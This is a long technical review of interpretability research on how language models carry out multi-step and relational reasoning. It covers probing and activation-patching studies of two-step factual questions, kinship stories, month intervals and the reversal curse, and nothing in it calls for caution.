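Pretrained models learn facts from text that researchers cannot fully inspect. To control which facts a model learned, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts. The larger of their two datasets had 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data contained every fact and a sample of questions that combined two, three or four facts. The test questions used combinations that were not in the training data.

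The models learned to answer two-, three- and four-step questions in a single pass, but they needed much more training data for each added step. They needed 20,000 examples for two-step questions, about 200,000 for three-step questions and about two million for four-step questions. With one million four-step examples, accuracy was still only 6.3 per cent, although the model had seen every individual fact.

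Yao and colleagues traced most of this need for extra training data to the number of relation combinations. With 20 relations, four steps allow 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences. When they allowed only one option for each of the first two relations, the model learned four-step questions from the original 20,000 examples. Teaching the model shorter questions first also reduced the number of examples it needed for four-step questions from two million to about 100,000.

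They then examined the model that had learned four-step questions. At every layer and position, they trained linear probes to identify the entity reached at each step. With 100 possible entities per step, chance accuracy was 1 per cent. The probes reliably identified all four entities only at the last position before the answer.

To test whether the model used these entities, they replaced the vector at that position with one from a question that differed only in the entity at one step. Changing the entity from the first step lowered the probability of the right answer most in layer 1, and changing the one from the second step mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. The entities from the remaining steps mattered in higher layers.

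This demonstrates layer-by-layer lookup more cleanly than the pretrained models do, because the design separates one intermediate entity from the rest. But the model had learned the task, so the interventions don't show whether a model given too few examples fails to form the intermediate entities, forms them too late, or forms them but doesn't use them.

Yao and colleagues also prove a minimum depth for a model that answers k-step questions:

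L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, p the number of bits used for each value, d the width of the vectors, and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on which person the question names, and it applies to the hardest sets of relations. Under these conditions, depth must eventually grow in proportion to the number of steps if everything else stays fixed. But the limit is extremely loose at realistic sizes. For a model with 16-bit values, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it would require a second layer only for chains of more than about a million steps. The measured order of the lookups is therefore much better evidence about these models than the theorem.

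### An entity in the wrong form

An intermediate entity can also be readable on time but still unusable for the second lookup. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested models that had to combine facts in ways their training had not covered. The model never completed the second lookup when the experimenters patched in vectors from the position where it completes the first. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the form in which a model predicts an entity and the form it needs as input. In the Mozart example, the model could represent "Maria" well enough to output her name but could not use that representation to look up her husband. Adding training examples that simply map an entity to itself ("Maria" to "Maria") restored two-step reasoning.

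*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports a similar explanation with a different patch. It replaced the intermediate entity's vector at layer 5 with the same entity's vector from a single-step question, and repeated the test throughout training. It concludes that success on new two-step questions depends on the model gradually aligning its representations of an entity across contexts.

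Mismatched representations would produce the same readouts as competition, since in both cases "Maria" is readable and the answer is wrong. But the repairs should differ. If the representations are mismatched, suppressing "Maria" at the output would not produce "Leopold", but replacing the vector with one from "Maria Anna Mozart's spouse is" should. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that Llama 2 models reliably recall the intermediate entity but often fail to apply it. Either explanation could account for this.

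### Larger models

Most of these experiments used older models with at most 14 billion parameters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, tested two-step questions in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 using a new readout called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how changing an intermediate vector would, on average, affect the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text. Unlike the logit lens, it corrects for differences in how layers represent information.

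For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" was readable in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the experimenters swapped the vector's components for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, swapping the intermediate entity produced the corresponding new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku and 70 per cent with Sonnet and Opus.

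A swap might work only because the vector for "ant" already contains a trace of "6". To check this, the experimenters also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate entity worked a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so the models were using it before they had computed the answer. Opus 4.5 followed a similar order in arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and then 42 reached the top of the readout, followed by 49 in the final layers.

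These results extend the evidence for sequential lookup to much more capable models, using an intervention that targets one concept at a time. But they don't explain failures, because Sonnet 4.5 already answered the two-step prompts almost perfectly. The lens is also uninformative in roughly the first third of the layers, where Biran and colleagues often found the intermediate entity, so it could not measure small delays there.

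### A missing entity is not a missing relation

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers tracked an entity. The prompt already named both relations, "mother" and "spouse", so the model didn't have to infer either. Biran and colleagues say that they did not examine how the relations enter the computation. Their results show that knowledge can be present in a failed run, but they can't show that the relation is present when an analogy fails.

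The explanations could still apply to analogies, because the relation in an analogy is an intermediate result. The relation could form too late for the second lookup. "Jane Austen" could also outscore "George Orwell", just as "Maria" outscores "Leopold", because both wrong answers are names the model needs to reach the right one.

A direct comparison would test the same fact with a prompt that names the relation, such as "Mozart's mother is", and an analogy that requires the model to infer it, such as "Alexander the Great is to Olympias as Mozart is to". The answer to both is "Maria". If the answer became readable several layers later in the analogies, and back-patching most often corrected the failures where it became readable latest, that would be good evidence that inferring the relation had left too few layers for the rest of the computation.

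## Relations stated in the prompt: family stories, months and hours

A model that fails on "Mozart's mother's spouse is" may have trouble recalling Mozart's family. Researchers can remove that difficulty by putting the family in the prompt: "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model then needs only the general rule that a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter, so missing facts about particular people can't explain a wrong answer. Questions about months and hours are similar, because they require little more than knowing the order of the calendar or the clock.

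### Family stories of two to ten steps

Curth and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models on stories from CLUTRR, a program that generates families and describes them one relationship at a time. One two-step story introduces Michael's son John and John's sister Elizabeth, then ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model should complete with "daughter". They generated 100 stories without distracting details for each length from two to ten steps. The allowed answers were 14 kinship words, each a single token.

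In these stories, the relation the model must infer is also the next word, so the logit lens suits them better than it suits the word-pair analogies. In every model, the lens began to assign very high probability to kinship words about two thirds of the way through the network. Phi-4 reached this point earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. But this measure adds up the probability of all 14 kinship words, so it would be just as high for a model that was about to answer "uncle" instead of "grandson".

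In most of the smaller models, accuracy measured layer by layer began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length, and it stayed low. In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This fits the idea that each extra step uses more layers, so a model could run out of layers before finishing a long chain, much as it can when lookups happen late in two-step factual questions.

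### Correct at an intermediate layer, wrong at the last

On the 100 ten-step stories, the logit lens ranked the right kinship word first for Phi-4-Reasoning in up to 50 per cent of cases at intermediate layers, but in 10 per cent at the last layer. On about 40 stories, then, the right word ranked first partway through the network but no longer did at the end.

A missing relation can't explain those errors, but the errors don't show that the model reasons badly either. At the last layer, the top token was often a row of underscores, like the blank in a worksheet. Curth and colleagues think the prompt format may be partly responsible, because they gave the model a plain story, while its developers had trained it on prompts in particular formats. The model might have answered many of the same stories correctly in its usual chat format.

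Ranking only the 14 kinship words at the last layer would help separate the two possibilities. If the right word still came first among them, the model would have kept the relation but given a blank a higher probability. If another kinship word had overtaken it, the last layers would have changed the model's answer to the question. The probability of kinship words also dipped in the final layers of almost all the other models, so the effect isn't limited to Phi-4-Reasoning, although the drop in accuracy was particularly striking there.

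### When the stated relations reach the answer

Curth and colleagues followed a relation through the network by changing one word of a story and then patching in vectors computed from the original. For example, if Jim has a brother called Adrian, and Adrian has a brother called Juan, then Juan is Jim's brother. Changing the second "brother" to "uncle" makes Juan Jim's uncle.

Let d be the model's score for "brother" minus its score for "uncle", and suppose that d is 4 for the original story and −2 for the changed one. (These numbers are invented.) The experimenter runs the changed story, replaces the vector at the changed word with the original vector at layer 10, and finds that d rises to 2.5. The recovery score is then:

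(2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

If the same patch at layer 20 raises d only to −1.4, recovery is 0.6 / 6 = 0.1. By layer 20, later positions have already received most of the information they use from the changed word, so restoring it has little effect. When the final position is patched instead, recovery becomes high only once that position has received the information. At layers where recovery is low at both positions, the information is passing through the tokens in between.

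In longer stories, recovery at the changed word fell at lower layers, particularly for relations in the middle of the story, so the models were passing information on earlier when there was more of it to combine. In stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, the final position also began to collect this information earlier. The researchers did not find this second effect again when they repeated the experiment with a wider range of relationships.

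Earlier mixing is the opposite of what we would expect if models failed on long stories because they started mixing too late. But the experiment can't settle the matter, because Curth and colleagues kept only stories where changing the relation changed the model's prediction, whether or not either prediction was right. The recovery score is meaningless without such a change. The stories they excluded, where changing the relation had no effect, are the failures most likely to involve missing relational information. The researchers also used at most 30 stories per condition and did not compare right answers with wrong ones.

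### Training models on the stories

They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. LoRA adjusted only the attention blocks, through a small set of added parameters, while full fine-tuning changed every parameter. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, but only the LoRA models kept their accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 steps.

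The fully fine-tuned models reached the right answer at higher layers for harder stories than for easier ones. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to use all their layers for stories of the lengths they trained on, which left none spare for longer stories. The models would then have failed because they had too few layers, even though every relation was available in the prompt. But full fine-tuning also destroyed the models' general ability to predict text, so they may have adapted too closely to the training stories in other ways.

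Both kinds of training taught the models to combine relationships before they reached the sentence that identifies which two people matter. When the researchers patched these models, restoring "brother" in a story that had been changed to "uncle" had little effect, while restoring "uncle" in a story changed to "brother" had much more. Their explanation is that the models attended more to "uncle", so its influence had already spread to later tokens that the patch didn't touch. A low recovery score can therefore mean that the rest of the story still carries a conflicting relation, even if the restored vector contains the right one.

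### Mosaics of Alice, Beth and Eve

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) investigated where a model keeps a relationship it reads in the prompt, such as Alice having a daughter Beth. They used 11 open-weight models with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 14 kinds of relationship, including family trees, ages, compass directions, company hierarchies and gene networks. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, followed by a question such as whether Carol's grandmother is Alice. Models above roughly ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so their answers did not depend on prior knowledge of the names.

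The researchers considered two ways a model could store a relationship. In the first, attribute tagging, the vector at "Beth" would contain something like "has mother Alice". Earlier research suggests that models store facts from training in this form. In the second, the model represents the structure of the story without names and attaches a name to each position in that structure. The vector at "Beth" would contain her name and her role as the middle person in a chain of three.

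To decide between them, they ran the model on the Alice, Beth and Carol story and saved the vectors at every layer for every token of the two statements. They did the same for a second story, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. Then they replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", held the combined set, which they call a mosaic, fixed, and had the model answer questions from it.

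After the swap, Gemma-3-27B named Alice as Eve's mother, and Daisy's probability barely rose. If Eve's vectors carried the tag "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy. The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and still identified Carol as Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. Asked for Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, which makes sense because the second "Beth" in the story was still in place.

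Word order could have produced some of these answers, since Eve's vectors came from the same position in their sentence as Beth's. Qin and colleagues tested this by swapping the positions of Alice's and Beth's vectors, and recording the two names at each other's positions in prompts padded with spaces. Neither test changed the answers much.

### Adding a name to a role

Names and roles combine in a simple way. For a name n in a role s, Qin and colleagues found that the vector is approximately a sum:

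a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

They tested this by recording the model's vector for Daisy twice, once when she was the first person in a chain and once when she was the last. Subtracting one vector from the other should cancel her name and leave only the difference between the two roles. They added this difference to Alice's vectors in a separate story and subtracted it from Carol's. The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged places. The method worked in most settings. The exceptions were all ordering relationships, possibly because tokens after each name held a copy of the original role.

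A search for "daughter of Alice" in Beth's vector may find nothing even though the model represents the relationship, because that vector holds a role and the rest of the relationship lies elsewhere. The same may not apply to "author of" at "Jane Austen", since that relationship comes from training, where the evidence for attribute tagging is stronger. But we can't assume that a relation always sits in the vector of one of the two entities it connects.

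A further experiment shows that a model can store the two directions of one relationship separately. Attention uses keys, which determine which earlier tokens a later token attends to, and values, which supply the information it retrieves. In Gemma-3-27B, name-specific information in about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, was enough to answer the family questions. The researchers replaced Alice's values among these with Daisy's. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but it named Daisy as Beth's mother. Testing only one direction would have made the relationship appear either intact or wrong, depending on the direction.

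### Links stored in pairs

The story never states that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. A model could work this out as soon as it reads Carol's name, or store only the two mother-daughter links and combine them when a question requires it. Qin and colleagues compared these possibilities with two stories that differ only in the first relationship:

| Story | First link | Second link | What Carol is to Alice |
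|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | Granddaughter |
| Source of the inserted vectors | Alice has mother Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | Sister |

They replaced the vectors for "has daughter Carol" in the original story with those from the other one. If these vectors already encode Carol as Alice's sister, the model should now answer that she is Alice's sister. If they encode only her link to Beth, the model should combine it with the original story's link between Alice and Beth, and answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The answers generally matched the second prediction, across models and kinds of relationship.

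The exceptions suggest that models sometimes do part of the work in advance. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two stories, Gemma-3-27B's answers to some two-step questions matched the story that supplied the inserted vectors, while its answers to others, with the same set of vectors, matched the story that received them. Llama-3.1-70B also departed from the main pattern in one case. Its vectors at the second "daughter" varied with both relationships, while those at "Carol" appeared to depend mainly on the latest one. These exceptions were clearest in the family trees.

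The fine-tuned CLUTRR models were different because they learned to combine relationships before reaching the question. The stories they trained on always ended in a question about a composed relationship, so working out the answer early would usually help. For a model without that training, combining relationships early is less useful because they may never be needed.

The unstated relationship can therefore be absent before the model reads the question, even if the model goes on to answer correctly. A probe for "granddaughter of Alice" at Carol's name might find nothing whether the model solves the item or fails it. A missing relation is evidence about a failure only if successful runs contain that relation at the same point. Lee and colleagues' comparison of solved and failed analogies meets this requirement in principle.

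Mosaics are not well suited to studying failures. The same model stores the relationships and reads them back, so Qin and colleagues warn that the results are hard to interpret when it can't do the task. If a small model wrongly answers that Alice is not Carol's grandmother, the links may be missing from its vectors, or it may be unable to combine them. Single-step questions would partly show which explanation is right. If the model can still name Beth's mother and Beth's daughter from the same vectors, both links are present and the failure must come from combining them.

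### Heads that compare relations

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested models on items that combine relationships stated in the prompt with general knowledge. In a simple item, John has an apple and Mary has a dog, and the model has to complete "So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". Harder items require two such inferences. In one, a biro belongs to Frida Kahlo and a telephone to Meryl Streep, and the model has to work out what kind of thing "the artist" does not have.

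GPT-4 averaged 71.5 per cent across the 384 tasks. On the hardest ones, which combined two inferences with a negation, it scored below 40 per cent. In the Llama family, including Vicuna, larger models had a wider gap between their performance on the separate parts and on the combined tasks. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The researchers then traced the computation in Vicuna-33B. In true-or-false tasks, they found two attention heads that signal a match between the statement and the facts in the prompt, and two that signal a mismatch. They report that interfering with the important heads they identified significantly affects performance. The four match and mismatch heads are in layers 14 and 15 of 60, about a quarter of the way up, although their signal reaches the final position much higher in the network. Searching only the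 middle and upper layers could therefore miss where the model compares the relationships.

Ni and colleagues chose eight tasks for this analysis partly because Vicuna-33B solves them with high accuracy. The circuits show how the model succeeds, so they don't reveal whether the true and false signals are absent, weak or outweighed when it fails.

### Intervals between months

The months tasks are closer to the word-pair analogies, because the model has to infer the relation from an example. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a message about a conference scheduled between January 13 and March 13. The message adds that this is the same time as "between May 13 and", and the answer is July. If A, B and C are the three months in order, numbered from 0 to 11, the interval and the answer D are:

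γ = B − A (mod 12)

D = C + γ (mod 12)

Arora and colleagues also used hours, weekdays and musical notes, and tested seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. On the months task, it ranked the right answer first 62.2 per cent of the time and in its top three 85.4 per cent. They mainly report top-three accuracy, which would be 25 per cent for random guessing among the twelve months.

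They ran all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations of months and recorded the vector φ at the last token, layer by layer. They then split each vector into parts that depend on one month, on two months together, or on all three:

φ(A, B, C) = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

The first term, μ, is the average vector over all the prompts. The term h_AB for January and March is the average of φ over all twelve possible third months, minus μ and the separate contributions of January and March. It is the effect of having those two months together in those two places. The three-way term h_ABC is what remains of φ after subtracting all the other terms.

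Next they measured how far each pairwise term depends only on the interval between its two months. They grouped the pairs by interval, so that January and March belong with February and April, and averaged the vectors in each group. The following ratio is equivalent to the measure they used:

m = mean squared length of the group averages / mean squared length of the individual vectors

A value of 1 means every pair with the same interval has the same vector. For random vectors, the expected value is about 0.09.

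### Clear structure without an effect

All three pairwise terms were strongly organised by interval. An experimenter could read the intervals between January and March, March and May, and May and January from the model's last vector. To find out which of the terms the model used, Arora and colleagues removed one at a time from the last token at a single layer and let the model continue. In a second experiment, they kept only the average vector and one term.

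| Term | What its structure follows | When removed | When kept alone with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | The interval from A to B | Accuracy drops most at layers 15 to 17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17 |
| B and C | The interval from B to C | Little effect | Accuracy drops sharply from about layer 15 |
| C and A | The interval from C to A | Little effect | Accuracy drops sharply from about layer 15 |
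| A, B and C | The answer, from about layer 18 | Accuracy drops sharply from about layer 18 | Accuracy rises above that of the unmodified model after layer 17 |

The interval between A and C would solve the problem, because January to May is four months and four months after March is July. The model represented this interval in a clear geometric form, but removing it made hardly any difference, so the information was present but unused.

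Some of this structure seems to arise just because months appear together. In a control prompt, Arora and colleagues listed talks on three dates and asked for the date of the second, which requires no arithmetic. The pairwise terms could still be strongly organised by interval, although they made up only a small part of the variation between vectors. The three-way term was not organised around an answer. A probe for the interval could therefore succeed on a prompt where the interval is irrelevant.

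The researchers intervened only at the last token, so a term with little effect there may still matter at an earlier position. The model can also sometimes recompute what they removed. Even so, the contrast with the A and B term is clear, and the same order of effects appeared in all seven models.

### Removing the relation

In their removal experiment, Arora and colleagues also tested what happens when a model loses the relation, which Lee and colleagues did not test in the word-pair analogies. Removing the A and B term at layer 15, about halfway up the network, lowered accuracy and kept the three-way term from developing as usual around layer 18. The later representation of the answer therefore depends on the earlier representation of the interval.

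The researchers also swapped one interval for another. Replacing the average vector for a two-month interval with the one for six months should shift the answer to the conference question from July to November. These swaps worked best at layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18 they had less effect, and the researchers had to change the representation of the answer instead. An interval that became available only at layer 20 would presumably come too late to help much.

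The models' representation of an interval is partly independent of its unit. Replacing the A and B term for months with the corresponding term for hours restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the original. The results varied by model and direction, and in the Llama models the hours term worked better in the months task than the months term did in the hours task. Opiełka and colleagues found no shared representation of "next" across lists and rows of symbols, but those tasks had much less in common than the months and hours tasks, which are both questions about a schedule.

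This is good evidence that losing relational information from the middle layers can make a model fail. It doesn't show that models usually fail for this reason, since the researchers caused the loss themselves. The A and B term also can't explain why a model solves one question and fails another with the same first two months, because it is an average over all possible third months. January and March have the same term whether the third month is May or October.

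### Better answers from less information

Surprisingly, when Arora and colleagues kept only the average vector and the three-way term in the upper layers, Llama-3.1-8B put the right month among its top three more often than the unmodified model did. They show the size of the gain only in plots. Similar gains appeared in some other models and tasks, but not all.

The researchers computed the three-way term from the model's own vectors without using the correct months, so the intervention did not supply the right answer. On some of the questions it had failed, the model therefore already had enough information at the final position to do better, but something else in the vector outweighed the answer, as "Maria" outweighed "Leopold" in the two-step factual questions.

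Arora and colleagues suggest that the other interaction terms may interfere with the computation in the last few layers. But removing either the B and C term or the C and A term alone barely changed accuracy, and the successful intervention also removed the terms for the individual months. One of those single-month terms might promote "May" or "June" because May is the last month mentioned. Removing only the three single-month terms, and separately only the three pairwise terms, would show which are responsible.

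The method could help explain individual failures, though it isn't a practical repair because splitting up the vectors for any one combination of months requires running every combination. For each wrong answer, researchers could check whether the three-way term points towards the right month, towards the month the model chose, or in no clear direction. Pointing towards the right month would mean that the right answer was present in the model but something else outweighed it. Pointing towards the chosen month would mean that the model had combined the three months wrongly. Only the lack of a clear direction would suggest that the information was missing.

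## Small models trained from scratch: when relational knowledge is known to be absent

Yao and colleagues trained models from scratch on invented facts to control what the models could learn. The same approach lets researchers leave out particular facts and test whether a model can infer them. Researchers then know what the model had a chance to learn, though not what it learned.

### Invented families

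Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, generated text about groups of three invented people, each with a random name and a job. They call each group a graph. In each graph, an inverse pair of relations, such as husband and wife, connects the first two people, and a symmetric relation, such as friend, connects the second and third. The text for the training graphs states both directions of each relation, for example "Gregory is the husband of Noah" and "Noah is the wife of Gregory". The text for 500 evaluation graphs, which the models also read during training, states only one direction.

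The models follow the design of GPT-2 and mostly have 12 layers. They first learned to predict the next token of this text, then practised answering questions about the training graphs. Zhu and colleagues used four kinds of test, shown here with shortened names and wording:

| Test | Fact the model has read | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | "Gregory is the husband of Noah", during training | "Who is the husband of Noah?" | Gregory |
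| Unstated inverse, trained names | The same | "Who is the wife of Gregory?" | Noah |
| Completion, unseen names | "Douglas is the wife of Eric", in the prompt | "Eric is the husband of" | Douglas |
| Question, unseen names | The same | "Who is the husband of Douglas?" | Eric |

The last two tests best show whether a model has learned a general rule, because the people in them don't appear in its training data.

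### How many examples the rule requires

With 2,000 training graphs, the models correctly answered over 95 per cent of the unstated-inverse questions about trained names, but almost none of the prompts with unseen names. Accuracy on completions with unseen names then rose to 18 per cent for inverse relations and 34 per cent for symmetric ones at 5,000 graphs, and to 95 and 97 per cent at 10,000. Accuracy on questions about unseen names rose sharply only above 20,000 graphs and reached about 85 per cent.

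Varying the wording helped only when there were enough graphs. With 2,000 graphs, accuracy on unseen names stayed at zero even with 100 differently worded paragraphs about each graph. With 10,000 graphs, the models completed 13.5 per cent of the inverse prompts when there was one paragraph about each graph, and 95 per cent when there were ten.

A model trained on 2,000 graphs could name Gregory's wife but not apply the same rule to Douglas and Eric, which may be because it learned a simple association between names. In the evaluation graphs, each person comes first in at most one sentence about another person, so the model could learn that Noah follows Gregory and answer correctly without using the word "wife". The general rule may therefore be missing at 2,000 graphs, despite the high score on trained names.

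The completion test also allows a shortcut, because the prompt names only two people and the answer is always the one named less recently. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching of this kind could solve some of the prompts. The steep rise may therefore partly mark the point at which the models learn to copy the other name. Models with just two layers reached about 85 per cent, which would fit such a simple rule.

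A harder test used the rule that if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 graphs and 47.6 per cent with 100,000. Zhu and colleagues regard this as the same kind of sudden improvement. But if the prompts follow this rule, they contain only two names besides A, and a model that picked one of them at random would score 50 per cent. The original prompts would test the inverse rule better if they included a third person, as in "Douglas is the wife of Eric. Eric is the friend of Alan. Eric is the husband of".

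### Layer readings above and below the threshold

Zhu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 1,800 completion prompts and tracked the first token of the correct name through the 12 layers.

| Training graphs | Accuracy, inverse and symmetric | Signal for the right name |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Near 0% for both | Weak until layers 8 to 10, then falls in the last two layers |
| 5,000 | 18% and 34% | Improves steadily from about layer 5 |
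| 10,000 | 95% and 97% | Improves steadily from about layer 5 |
| 20,000 | Near-perfect for both | Improves steadily from about layer 5 |

This result is the closest controlled match to Lee and colleagues' finding. A model that had seen too few examples of the rule had a weak signal in its middle layers and failed, while models that had seen enough had a strong signal and succeeded.

However, the lens tracks the answer, "Douglas", and not the relation. At 2,000 graphs, the right token had an average rank worse than about 125 until layer 8. The data contain only 100 first names, so a readout that reflected only "a first name comes next" would rank the right one about 50th on average. The lens may therefore work badly at those early layers, which makes the poor ranks weak evidence about whether the model represented "husband of".

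The later layers also complicate the idea that something was missing. At 2,000 graphs, the average probability of the right name rose to about 15 per cent before dropping, compared with about 1 per cent for a first name picked at random. So on some prompts the model had probably begun to favour the right name before the last layers shifted towards something else, as happened with Phi-4-Reasoning on the family stories.

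The model trained on 5,000 graphs is a useful counterexample because it failed on most prompts even though its layer curves closely resemble those of the successful models. One possible reason is that the lens followed only the first token of a three-part name, so the model could have got "Douglas" right and the rest wrong. Zhu and colleagues also averaged over all prompts for each model. They compared models with different training, whereas Lee and colleagues compared solved and failed items within one model. Zhu and colleagues could make the same comparison by plotting the 5,000-graph model's solved and failed prompts separately.

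### The reversal curse

A result from the same experiments supports the opposite conclusion. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model might fail because it lacks relational knowledge, in that it hasn't learned that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". Or it might fail because of word order, since training on "Gregory is the husband of Noah" trains it to produce "Noah" after "Gregory" but not "Gregory" after "Noah".

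Swapping the names does not always give a fair test. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, the reversed question has to use a valid inverse of the original relation. In Zhu and colleagues' invented world, every relation has exactly one inverse, so they could vary the relation and the order of the names separately:

| | Names in the trained order | Names in the opposite order |
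|---|---|---|
| Stated relation | "Gregory is the husband of who?" | "Who is the husband of Noah?" |
| Inverse relation | "Who is the wife of Gregory?" | "Noah is the wife of who?" |

Accuracy was far lower in the right-hand column for both relations. With 2,000 graphs, the models reached at most about 50 per cent on facts they had read but had to recall in the opposite order, compared with over 95 per cent on unstated inverse facts in the trained order. The form of the question can't explain the gap, because both columns include questions starting with "Who is". Symmetric relations showed a similar gap, even though "friend" is its own inverse.

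Zhu and colleagues conclude that reversal failures come mainly from word order and not from a missing understanding of inverse relations. The role of word order is well supported, since "Who is the husband of Noah?" uses the same relation as the training sentence and a model doesn't need to understand inverses to answer it. It is less certain that the models understand inverse relations, because the high scores in the trained order could come from a simple association between Gregory and Noah.

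The models' recall of jobs also supports the role of word order. The training text stated jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of Gregory" and "Gregory works as a chef"), and the models recalled them almost equally well in either direction. The control is imperfect because there are only 300 jobs but up to a million possible names. Stating the same family facts in both orders would be a cleaner comparison.

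The other comparison used a diffusion language model of the same size, which learns to fill in randomly masked words using the text on both sides and so gets practice in both directions. It recalled family facts almost equally well in either order, with the reversed questions about 4 per cent ahead on average. But Zhu and colleagues also changed its training data, breaking many paragraphs into single sentences or smaller groups, and they describe the procedure they used to train it as immature. They consider only the small size of the gap reliable.

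### A fact stored in one direction

A reversal failure can still involve a different kind of missing information. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse lookup at zero. Such a model may have learned how husbands relate to wives, but it has nothing stored that leads from Noah to Gregory.

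Training in both directions may store the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse, including ones based on masking. They found that a model could recall an entity in reverse only if training had explicitly required it to predict that entity. Their probes suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries, with little evidence of a shared representation. The small gap in Zhu and colleagues' diffusion model therefore doesn't show that the model understands inverse relations any better.

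Word order probably can't explain many of the failed word-pair analogies. In their knowledge filter, Lee and colleagues had already confirmed that the model could complete "The author of 1984 is", which goes from title to author, as the analogy does.

### Relational structure that appears only in successful models

In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found cases where left-to-right models overcame the reversal curse. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and trained 12-layer models on them. For half the families, the training text named each parent's sons and daughters but left out who each child's father and mother were.

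All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Their ability to infer the missing parents depended partly on weight decay, a setting that pushes a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages pure memorisation. With weight decay below 1, every model did badly at this inference. At higher values, some models still failed, while others were almost perfect.

Kim and colleagues then probed one model of each kind. For a relation r, their main probe scores a pair of people as follows:

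f_r(s, o) = sᵀ M_r o

Here s and o are the model's vectors for the two people at one layer, and M_r is a matrix fitted to the relation. The score should be near 1 if the relation holds between them and near 0 if it doesn't. Swapping the two people is equivalent to transposing the matrix, so the transpose of a matrix for "husband" is a matrix for "wife". In the successful model, the probe's accuracy peaked above 95 per cent in layers 6 to 9. In the failing model, it stayed low at every layer, often near the 33 per cent expected from a probe that ignores the first person.

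In these experiments, the relational structure is present in the middle layers of a model that succeeds and apparently absent in one that fails. This supports the missing-relation explanation better than Zhu and colleagues' layer readings do, because the probe tests the relation itself. But Kim and colleagues tested the probe on families whose facts both models had learned in full. The failing model could recall those relationships when asked, so it must have stored them in some other form, but it lacked the particular organisation that would let it work out the reverse relationships.

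The experiment also doesn't show that this structure causes the success, because weight decay may produce both. Kim and colleagues suggest intervening on the attention heads that match the fitted matrices, but they haven't done so.

Kim and colleagues' results also raise a question about the word-order explanation, because Zhu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, within the range where all of Kim and colleagues' models failed. Stronger weight decay might have reduced the reversal gap without any change in word order. However, Kim and colleagues' task was easier in one respect. Everyone in a family shared a middle and last name, so the model only had to find the right first name within the family. Zhu and colleagues mostly report single training runs, and Kim and colleagues' results varied between runs with the same settings, so it would be worth repeating Zhu and colleagues' experiment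 at several levels of weight decay.

Zhu and colleagues' evidence from pretrained models is also limited. They continued training GPT-2 small on their invented text, and its accuracy on inverse completions rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with 30,000 graphs and to 99 per cent with 50,000. They didn't test the model on reversed questions. The training text came entirely from templates, so the thresholds may be very different for ordinary language.

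### Facts the upper layers can't retrieve

An earlier experiment found that information was missing from the model's parameters, although the relation and the intermediate entity were both readable. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions that combined some of them. They kept 5 per cent of the facts out of the two-step training questions, so the model saw these facts only in isolation.

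The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it could answer at most 9.2 per cent of new two-step questions built from the other facts. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On questions built from the isolated facts, the model still scored zero after two million steps.

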